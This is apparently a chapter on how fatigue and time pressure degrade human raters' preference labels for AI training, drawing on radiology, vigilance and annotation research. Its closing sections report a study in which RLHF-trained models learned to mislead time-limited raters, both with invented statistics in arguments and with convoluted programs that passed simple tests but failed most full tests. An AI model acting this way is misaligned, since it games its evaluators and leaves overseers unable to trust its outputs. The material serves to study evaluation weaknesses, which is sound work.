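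The experiment has clearer implications for the written reasons that some developers collect with each label. If a software fault reversed the recorded choices, most raters would probably not notice when asked to explain them. A plausible explanation is also weak evidence of what led to a choice, since about a fifth of the justifications given after a swap described merits of the answer the rater had rejected.

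## Fatigue and time on task

Attention can also decline over a session. During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. To reproduce the problem in a laboratory, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). Mackworth advised limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

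Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. They have found it steepest when events come quickly, when the signal is faint and when the observer has to hold a lot in memory. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Among about 600 studies, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four that looked for the decrement in people doing their real jobs: two of radar operators, one of baggage screeners and one of radiologists reading mammograms.

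### Eye strain, sleep loss and boredom

The vigilance decrement can appear within an hour in someone who is wide awake. Hours of close work cause a different kind of fatigue by straining the eyes, which then focus and align less well. Sleep loss slows thinking and weakens memory. It can also cause microsleeps, lapses of a few seconds that people often don't notice (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*). A bored person may still be able to do the task well but has stopped trying. Psychologists disagree about whether the vigilance decrement comes from too much mental effort or from too little to do.

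Researchers can measure tiredness with questionnaires, eye strain with eye tests and alertness with reaction tests. But *Fatigue in radiology*, a review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), found very little research linking these measurements to radiologists' errors. Most studies instead compare accuracy at two times, such as morning and evening, and infer that fatigue caused the difference.

### Before and after a day's work

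In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) had 20 radiologists and 20 residents look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which showed one. Each person read the set once before a day of clinical work and once after. After work, they reported more fatigue and eye strain and had more trouble focusing their eyes. Their accuracy at detecting fractures, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

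In terms of pairwise choices between a fracture and a normal case, the error rate rose from 11.5% to 14.8%, an increase of more than a quarter. Discriminability (d′) fell from about 1.7 to 1.5.

Krupinski's group repeated the test in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (2012), in which 22 radiologists and 22 residents searched moving sequences of chest CT images for a lung nodule. The residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, while the radiologists showed no such drop. In a third study, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours found major fractures on CT scans as well as 20 rested ones from earlier experiments (areas of 0.945 and 0.944). Major fractures may be too obvious for a tired radiologist to miss. None of the three studies checked whether the people who felt most tired made the most mistakes.

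Night work had a larger effect in an experiment by Hanna and colleagues. Five senior radiologists and seven residents read 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them with fractures, after a day shift and after a night shift, each nine hours long. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton give the accuracy scores as 0.926 after the day shift and 0.806 after the night shift. Since the shifts were equally long, the difference seems to reflect sleep loss or the body clock more than hours worked.

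Eye tracking gives some idea of what went wrong. In the study by Aquino and colleagues, the readers took 36 seconds per case after a night shift, compared with 25 after a day shift, so they were not rushing. They took 15 seconds instead of 11 to first look at a fracture. They looked at the fractures they missed for an average of 547 milliseconds, down from 689. That average fell below the 600-millisecond cut-off that Kundel and Nodine used, so the typical miss changed from a decision error to a recognition error. This evidence is tentative because the study had only 12 readers and their gaze times varied widely.

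### Over a single session

Performance can also change while a reader works through one set of images. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six laboratory studies, two of which were combined. The table gives the change from the start to the end of a session, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

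| Task | Cases per session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT | 100 | −41* | +3 |
| Lung nodules on chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | +5 |
| Bone fractures on X-rays | 60 | −1 | +27* |
| Cancers on mammograms | 50 | −7 | +7 |
| Cancers on mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* |

In the three longest sessions, readers caught fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms as they went on, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting an abnormality. In the shortest, they improved on both measures, as if they were warming up. In every study that recorded time, readers sped up by 9% to 23%. Eye tracking in the sessions of 50 mammograms showed that readers' eyes reached abnormalities as quickly at the end as at the beginning but stayed on them for 0.6 seconds less.

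The 41-point fall on CT scans is far larger than any that Krupinski's group found after a whole day of varied work. The CT experiment had the features that make a vigilance decrement worse, since each case contained many images and the computer scrolled through them at a fixed speed. But it used only a few case orders, so some later cases may have been harder. None of the six studies was designed to measure change within a session.

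### More than a million mammograms

In English breast screening, two readers work separately through each batch of about 35 women's mammograms. If both tire as they go and read in the same order, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. Reversing the order for one reader would give those women one fresh reader. The CO-OPS trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), tested this idea on almost 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres. Software chose at random, for each of some 37,700 batches, whether the two readers saw the cases in the same order or in opposite orders.

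The two readers found cancer at almost the same rate whether they worked in opposite orders (0.88% of women) or the same order (0.87%). If vigilance had fallen in the usual way, opposite orders should also have produced more disagreements, because a fresh reader would catch cancers that a tired one missed. But readers disagreed on about 3.5% of women in both groups. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where it was hidden.

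The batches may have been too short, because a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes and the vigilance decrement in laboratory studies is usually complete only after 25 to 35 minutes. In their 2024 analysis of the same trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore joined consecutive batches into longer sessions, counting a session as over only when a reader had entered no decision for 20 minutes. They also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed within three years of a clear screening result.

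| Position in session | Women recalled for tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.7% | 74 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.7% | 61 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.2% | 55 seconds |

As they worked through the list, readers got faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no statistically significant change in the cancers they found. This is consistent with readers needing stronger evidence to recall a woman while remaining equally able to tell cancers from normal cases. A break partly reversed the trend, and readers recalled more women just afterwards. Differences between the women can't explain the trend, because it appeared whether readers worked through the list forwards or backwards.

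Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that these readers had no significant vigilance decrement, but their estimate is compatible with a small one. The odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional mammograms, which compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 mammograms, with a margin of error from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,000 women found a similar 5% fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases, along with a 19% fall in false alarms. The Norwegian figures are limited because they leave out missed cancers and because radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later. Still, the two countries' results are closer than their usual descriptions, "no decrement" and "a small decrement", suggest.

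Readers with a very loose criterion can become stricter without missing many more cancers. At the start of a session, readers in England recall many women with only slight signs of cancer, most of whom turn out to be healthy. If they stop recalling women with the weakest signs, they avoid many false alarms and miss few additional cancers. A reader who was already strict would miss more cancers after the same shift.

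### Late in the shift and at night

Hospital records show more errors towards the end of long shifts. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared residents' first reports on 8,062 examinations with the final versions, and found major discrepancies in 2% of reports from the last two hours of long shifts and 1% of earlier ones. *Errors in Radiology*, a review, adds that 29% of the errors in this study came in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts. If errors were equally likely at every hour, the share would be 17%. With an even workload, doubling the error rate in those two hours would raise the share to about 29%, which matches the review's figure.

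A much larger study of 2.9 million examinations also linked major discrepancies to longer shifts, heavier workloads and later hours in a shift. Aquino and colleagues report that radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. Few people rate AI outputs for 12 hours at a stretch, although some may start rating after a full day at another job.

Differences between day and night are smaller. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans, Aquino and colleagues report major discrepancies in 0.13% of examinations by day and 0.14% overnight, a difference of one in 10,000. For MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, which are more complex, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight.

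Some studies have found no effect. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* compared the first impressions of radiographers, who take the X-rays, across shifts and found no significant difference in accuracy. In part of the CO-OPS data, readers called back about 7% more women for further tests in the evening than at other times but did not find significantly more or fewer cancers.

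Two studies suggest the opposite. In a children's radiology service, colleagues flagged the fewest mistakes in reports written between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although the workload per radiologist was highest then. Night work may attract people who tolerate it well. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists in Shanghai. Senior radiologists corrected 29% of reports from the first part of the day shift and 22% from the rest. For the night shift, the figures were 23% and 19%.

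Lighter work probably explains part of the improvement, especially at night, when reports fell from 30 an hour in the first half of the shift to 10 in the second. The corrections also depend on the senior radiologists, who were working shifts too. If they tired, they may have missed more mistakes, which would have made the juniors' work seem to improve. A developer who has one tired rater check another's labels would have the same problem, which gold items avoid because their answers are fixed in advance.

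### Why laboratories find more fatigue than clinics

Control over pace is probably one reason. Mackworth's observers could not pause the clock, and the readers in the CT experiment could not slow the scrolling. A mammogram, however, stays on the screen until the reader decides, and the reader chooses when to take a break. An airport study fits this explanation. It found no difference in simulated threats caught between baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes and others who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked. Among the 22 screeners, performance declined over time only when the bags came quickly.

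Effort may also differ, because a dull task is easier to neglect when no real patient is at risk. English screening readers get regular feedback, including monthly reviews of cancers that appeared after a negative result, which may keep their standards steady.

Theories of both the vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect predict a steeper decline when targets are rare. Cancer is present in fewer than 1% of screening cases but in about half the cases in a typical laboratory set, so these theories predict a steeper decline in the clinic. However, screening readers know from the start that cancer is rare, while readers in an experiment have to learn how common it is as they go. Part of the change over an experimental session may therefore be due to this adjustment rather than fatigue.

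Experience seems to partly protect readers from fatigue. A day's work reduced accuracy among residents in the CT experiment but not among qualified radiologists, and residents lost more accuracy than radiologists in the fracture test. Waite and colleagues report that night shifts lengthened viewing times most for residents, but that fatigue also affected senior radiologists, who moved their eyes much as rested residents do. This protection may apply only to work a person knows well. Fatigue had little effect in the English programme, where every reader examines at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year.

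Choosing between two AI answers is more like reading mammograms than watching Mackworth's clock, because the text stays on the screen and the rater usually decides when to move on, though quotas and timers can take that control away. However, most raters have much less practice than mammogram readers and less reason to care about each item.

The effect of fatigue also depends on how it changes raters' behavior. If long sessions mainly make raters need more evidence before they flag an answer as unsafe, they will flag fewer unsafe answers as the day goes on. Their choices between answers should suffer less, because pairwise choices depend little on that threshold. If raters start to skip text, they will do worse at both tasks.

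### When a labelling job drags on

Direct evidence on fatigue in data labelling is scarce and hard to interpret, as the most detailed recent study shows. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. They worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a version of kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance.

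To check whether the students had gone on "autopilot", the researchers counted how many times in a row each student gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more became more common for two of the three students from the fifth batch onward, when agreement fell most sharply.

But long runs also occur by chance. If labels come in random order and a share p of them belongs to each category, the average run length is

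$$L = \frac{1}{1 - \sum p^2}$$

In the final dataset, 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. If a batch had 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would be 1.8 even with perfectly attentive raters. A modest change in the mix of tweets could therefore account for much of the increase.

Agreement depended much more on when the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time were in a similar state and read borderline cases in the same way. A simpler possibility is that they sat together and talked. To label the same tweet in the same minute hundreds of times, they must have been working at the same pace, and 0.98 is very high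 for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. If they did confer, this inflated the 0.98, and part of the drop to 0.65 occurred because they were labelling independently.

Another possible explanation is the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines, and the last ran into preparation for the end of the semester. The students then spread their work over more days and perhaps gave it less attention. Working faster does not seem to be the cause. Their speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and they had spent no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about. The study had only three raters and no known answers, so it cannot establish whether anyone became less accurate.

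Experiments on the order of questions allow firmer conclusions about cause, because researchers assign the order at random. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) paid 917 crowdworkers to judge up to 50 tweets each for hate speech and for offensive language. Some answered both questions about one tweet before going on to the next. Others answered one question for all their tweets, then went through them again for the other question. The table shows the share of tweets that raters labelled "yes".

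| Arrangement | Hate speech, asked first | Hate speech, asked second | Offensive, asked first | Offensive, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions for each tweet | 29.6% | 28.2% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| One question for all tweets, then the other | 33.5% | 31.8% | 59.0% | 54.4% |

Asking about offensive language second made almost no difference when the question came seconds after the one about hate speech. When it came after a full pass through the tweets, the share of "yes" answers fell by 4.6 percentage points. Fatigue could explain this drop if tired raters look less hard for a problem, and Kern and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason why labels from the second pass seemed to be of lower quality. But raters who have just checked 50 tweets for hate speech may also find ordinary rudeness mild by comparison. The hate speech results support the fatigue explanation less, because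 the share of "yes" answers to that question fell by about the same small amount in both arrangements.

Question order can affect labels for reasons other than fatigue. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues describe, raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first and in 39.3% when asked about it second. The share they called offensive hardly changed. Raters do not tire noticeably between two questions about one tweet, so the first answer must have influenced the second in some other way. A developer who sees labels drift over a session should therefore check whether earlier items or questions could have caused the change.

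### How little anyone has measured in preference data

There is even less evidence about fatigue in preference labeling. Public datasets often record when a rater made each choice, but they don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually leave out breaks, workload and time already spent on the job. Without that information, researchers can't tell which labels came from tired raters. Even research on assigning work to alert raters has had to assume the size of the effect. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated raters whose performance dropped by 2% or 4% when they were tired. The simulation shows how a scheduling system could respond to such a drop, but it provides no evidence that tiredness lowers real raters' performance.

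Developers could measure the effect of fatigue by giving the same pairs to some raters early in a session and to others late. If fatigue raised the error rate as much as it did in Krupinski's fracture test, from 11.5% to 14.8%, and raters erred independently, agreement between two raters would fall from 80% to 75%. A developer would have a good chance of detecting that fall with about 1,200 pairs judged by two people early and the same number judged by two people late, which is a small experiment for a company that collects tens of thousands of labels.

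### The rater-state hypothesis

Random mistakes by tired raters tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. They are concerned less with ordinary tiredness than with distress, for example among people who spend weeks reading about abuse, violence or self-harm. They suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval over answers that also steer the user towards practical help.

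Their model of the effect is simple. If a share f of labels comes from raters in a distressed state, and that state changes the chance of preferring an answer by δ, the overall preference becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where p₀ is the preference without any distress. If a fifth of the labels are affected and distress adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the 3 points. Both inputs are illustrations, however, and no one has measured either.

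Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. The longer raters have worked with disturbing content, the more they prefer unconditionally approving answers.
2. In the trained model, the comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
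4. When a user is in distress, affected models offer more approval, relative to redirection, than other models do.
5. On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, such as hints of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that developers keep private. The other four are about the finished model, which could behave as predicted for other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company might deliberately train its model to be emotionally engaging. They try to rule out this explanation by assuming that general training for warmth would make a model about equally warmer on every topic. That assumption is doubtful, because a developer has good reason to make a model especially gentle with people in distress.

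The hypothesis also rests on evidence from related jobs. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say direct evidence from preference ranking remains limited. Radiology studies offer little help because they measure whether tired people miss things, not whether distress changes people's preferences. A developer could test the first prediction by randomising when raters see disturbing prompts and having all of them judge the same neutral and emotional pairs before and after.

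## Time pressure

Even a rested rater with a good screen will make mistakes if there is too little time to read. Some raters hurry because of a timer or quota, and others because they earn more by finishing more items. Both groups decide before they have seen all the evidence, and how much this matters depends on the task.

### What a rater gives up by deciding sooner

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. A person comparing two options gathers evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total. On average the total drifts towards the better option at a rate v, while random noise of size σ pushes it back and forth. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches +a and the worse one if it reaches −a. The drift rate v is high when the options clearly differ, and the threshold a is the amount of evidence the person demands before deciding. The model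 gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va/\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. With v and σ both equal to 1, the results are as follows (the unit of time is arbitrary):

| Threshold a | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
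| 1.5 | 1.36 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the time by about 70% and reduces accuracy from 88% to 73%. Three hurried labels would therefore cost a developer slightly less than one careful label, but their majority would be right only 82% of the time, so the single careful label is still better.

The accuracy formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with 2va/σ² as the gap between the two scores. Halving the threshold halves the gap, from two points to one, although the answers have not changed. Haste therefore lowers the attention multiplier, which measures how strongly a real difference in quality affects the label.

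A fixed timer is less efficient than letting raters choose when to stop. With v and σ equal to 1, a rater who spends exactly 0.76 units of time on every pair is 81% accurate. A rater who decides once the evidence is strong enough, and averages the same 0.76 units, is 88% accurate. The timer makes the first rater spend extra time on pairs that are already clear and stop early on pairs that are still in doubt. A limit on the total time for a batch would avoid this problem.

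The model suits choices that take a second or two. It fits judgments of long texts less well because the evidence in them does not arrive steadily. For example, a false claim in the last paragraph cannot affect the decision until the rater reads it.

### Radiologists who read faster

In a 2015 pilot study, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues measured how long five radiologists normally took to report CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that speed and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. The radiologists had major misses in 10% of scans at normal speed (6 of 60) and 27% at double speed (16 of 60). Four of the five did worse at double speed.

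The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With 60 scans at each speed, the margin of error for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Radiologists who suddenly have to double their speed may also do worse than those used to a fast pace. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to an average workload.

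Time pressure can reduce some kinds of error. In an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, 14 radiologists reported on three batches of 30 images at different speeds and raised fewer false alarms under pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their original time, though they said they could not have kept up that pace.

Some evidence suggests that when people read medical images quickly, their errors are mainly oversights. In an analysis of 254 errors by brain and spine radiologists, 190 were failures to notice an abnormality and 64 were misjudgments of something the radiologist had seen. The radiologists had been reading about six cases an hour when they overlooked something, compared with about five when they misjudged something they had seen. This fits the idea that hurried readers search less of the image.

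Hospital records cover far more cases than these experiments, but they can't separate the effect of speed from other differences between radiologists. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, examined 5,191 CT scans of the colon that seven radiologists had read at two English hospitals. They estimated reading time from the gap between one report and the next, using only scans that the radiologist had called normal, because a scan with a polyp takes extra time to describe. Radiologists who were slower than their colleagues at the same hospital found more polyps, but the effect was small. A 16% longer reading time went with a 1% higher detection rate.

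Comparing the two hospitals gives the opposite result. Radiologists at one spent an average of 17 minutes on a normal scan and found polyps in 12.2% of patients, while those at the other spent 35 minutes and found them in 9.5%. Differences in patients, software or working habits could explain this, which is why Obaro and colleagues compared each radiologist only with others at the same hospital. But individual radiologists could also differ in similar ways. A careful one may read slowly and find more polyps without the extra time being the cause.

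The number of examinations per shift is another rough measure of time pressure. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted 643 errors at a US teaching hospital over seven years. There were 1.34 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts with 19 or fewer examinations, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts with more than 28. The rate reached 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 examinations, about 2.3 times the rate on shifts with 19 or fewer.

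The researchers chose the cut-offs that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They also lacked data on how difficult the scans were. If busy shifts contained more simple scans, as Ivanovic and colleagues think possible, the true effect of a heavy workload could be larger than it appears. Shifts lasted between 6 and 12 hours, so a busy shift was not necessarily a hurried one, and long shifts also cause tiredness.

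Radiologists disagree about how to read this evidence. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises a review by Muroff and Berlin, who set out the argument that pressure to produce more leads to missed findings, but note that many of the studies involve few radiologists and few images. Radiologists now read seven times as many images per minute as they did before the shift to digital images, according to *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's own survey of 35 radiologists in southern France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes for each.

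### Slow answers can be a sign of difficulty

Slower readings were less accurate in another study by Ivanovic's group. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, reports that errors were more likely on busy shifts (odds ratio 1.27) but also on examinations that had taken longer to read (1.18). A natural explanation is that difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors. This seems more likely than the headline's claim that errors slow down the work.

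The drift-diffusion model predicts both patterns. Keep the threshold at 1 and the noise at 1, and let only the difficulty of the comparison change:

| Comparison | Drift rate v | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.33 | 99.8% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.98 | 62% |

Across these comparisons, slower decisions are less accurate. But on any one comparison, a rater who takes longer because they wait for more evidence will be more accurate. A study that pools easy and hard cases can therefore find that time makes no difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes such a result. Radiologists spent 25.8 minutes on CT scans whose reports contained a discrepancy and 25.0 minutes on comparable scans without one. With only 27 CT scans, the study could also easily have missed a real difference.

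The time a person takes to choose can also reveal how strongly they prefer one option. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, tested this on 30 people who compared mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers combined the Bradley–Terry formula for the choices with a second formula for the time. In one version, the average time for a choice is

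$$\text{mean time} = e^{-(c_1\,|U_1 - U_2| \,+\, c_2)}$$

Here U₁ and U₂ are the values of the two contracts to that person, c₁ is how strongly a difference in value speeds up the choice, and c₂ reflects the person's usual pace. A quicker choice is evidence of a larger difference in value. Jiang and colleagues reconstructed people's preferences better with the times and eye-tracking data together than from choices alone.

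AI developers could try the same with preference labels. The mouse-tracking study of Anthropic's data gives some reason to think it would work, since raters who disagreed had also read more slowly. But the time to compare two AI answers depends heavily on their length, and length matters much less with a short table of contract terms. A very quick label could mean that one answer was clearly better or that the rater didn't read them. A three-minute limit on every decision would also remove the long times that would have identified the hardest pairs.

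### Tasks where a time limit does little harm

The most favourable evidence on time limits comes from people who judge whether a document is relevant to a search topic. Researchers use these judgments to test search engines. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers in the United States and India judge documents with and without time limits, and compared their answers with experts' answers. They concluded that time limits improved quality, which was best at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

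Without a time limit, workers made half of their judgments in 13 seconds or less, and a tenth in about three seconds. When the researchers imposed a 15-second limit on the same documents, agreement with one set of expert judgments hardly changed. Cohen's kappa went from 0.50 to 0.49 for American workers and from 0.47 to 0.50 for Indian workers. In a separate test with other documents, much shorter limits reduced agreement, with kappa for the American workers falling from 0.52 at 15 seconds to 0.39 at three seconds.

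The best results came when every document stayed on the screen for a set time and workers could not answer early. With 30 seconds, kappa was 0.61 for American workers and 0.50 for Indian workers. The fixed time made most workers spend longer on each document, so the benefit may have come from preventing haste. The peak could also be partly due to chance, because the test used only 40 documents and the American figure was back down to 0.54 at 37.5 seconds.

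Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, tested 48 people, nearly all students, in a laboratory. Each judged the relevance of 120 documents, half of which were relevant, with a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document. When the time ran out, the document disappeared, but the person could still answer.

| Time limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant documents found | Irrelevant documents accepted |
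|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

Accuracy barely changed, but people with less time accepted significantly more irrelevant documents. The rates imply a discriminability (d′) of about 1.0 at both 15 and 30 seconds and 1.1 at 60 seconds, so most of the change was in the criterion, with these students more willing to say yes under pressure. Edwards's radiologists instead raised fewer false alarms. A developer therefore can't assume that hurried raters will become either stricter or more lenient.

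The 60-second limit hardly constrained people, who used only 17 seconds on average. Even the 15-second limit ran out on only 18% of documents. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) reports the same comparison with 60 participants, and the 15-second limit again made judging faster without a significant loss of quality.

Relevance is unusually easy to judge quickly because a reader can often recognise a document's subject from a small part of it. In half of Rahbariasl's trials, people saw one paragraph, chosen by an algorithm, instead of the whole document. They were at least as accurate with the paragraph (72% against 70%) and took 11 seconds instead of 15. Checking an AI's answer for false statements requires reading all of it, because an error may be in any paragraph and can't be detected from the others. Some preference labels probably resemble relevance judgments,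 for instance when one answer ignores the question, but those that depend on the accuracy of a long answer do not.

### Raters on the clock

Whether a timer is too short depends on how much the rater has to read. At the speed of the readers in the mouse-tracking study, a rater would need more than five minutes to read one of NVIDIA's thousand-word items, before checking any facts or writing reasons. Mouse tracking slows people down somewhat, so raters would probably read faster without it, but with two or three minutes for such an item they would still have to skip much of it.

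Outsiders know about raters' timers and quotas mainly from what raters tell journalists and from surveys of workers. These accounts can establish that a rule existed, especially if several people on the same project describe it independently. They are weaker evidence of how common the rule is, because people with complaints have more reason to speak and people who fear losing their work may stay silent. Raters may also know that they rushed, but neither they nor the journalists have the correct answers, so their accounts can't show how many labels were wrong. Only the developer can link the time spent on each label to its accuracy.

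Payment per item can create pressure even without a strict timer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how little extra raters can earn by being careful. Raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. Guessing immediately would earn them $2.25 per question on average. Before the AI had gone through RLHF, raters who used the full three minutes were right about 58% of the time, which would earn them about $2.37 per question, or 12 cents more than guessing.

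These raters did use their three minutes, but they had been carefully selected and were closely monitored. The researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a ten-question trial, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the AI. For a second task, checking computer programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students, and kept ten. They dismissed some for carelessness and others for submitting evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's work. To discourage the use of ChatGPT, they blocked copying from the page.

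The case shows that even a small study that pays well can attract raters who hand the job to an AI, but we can't tell from the dismissals how common this is. The ten programmers left for different reasons, so at most half of the group was caught using a chatbot, and others may have done so unnoticed.

A label from a chatbot defeats the purpose of asking a person, and ordinary quality checks may not catch it. Two raters who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will probably agree, even when the chatbot is wrong. A very short response time might reveal that they used one, but a rater can easily wait before submitting.

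### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF improves an AI's work or only makes it look better to people with limited time. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. Raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

In the question-answering task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and two possible answers. The AI picked an answer and argued for it. The raters saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They would have had to read about five times as fast as most adults to finish the passage in that time, so they could only search it for relevant parts. The correct answers came from several people who had read the passages with no time limit.

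In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem in APPS, a standard set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

The researchers used three kinds of reward for training. For question answering, one reward model had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two AI answers. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The rule's correlation with raters' judgments (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

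| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgments wrong, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Raters approved more outputs after RLHF in all three cases, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong on 58.5% of questions after RLHF, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

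The raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. On questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests. They were close to the time limit in every condition, which suggests that many would have used more time if they could.

The AI's wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before RLHF, an argument might start in favor of one answer and end in favor of the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the AI supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the rater wrote that the figures showed the answer was correct.

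The programs changed in a similar way. In one example, the original program was wrong but clearly laid out, and it failed the first test a rater tried. The program written after RLHF used nested loops that raters struggled to follow, so they relied on tests, and it passed every test they wrote. But it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original. Training had rewarded programs for passing the simple tests that raters had time to write.

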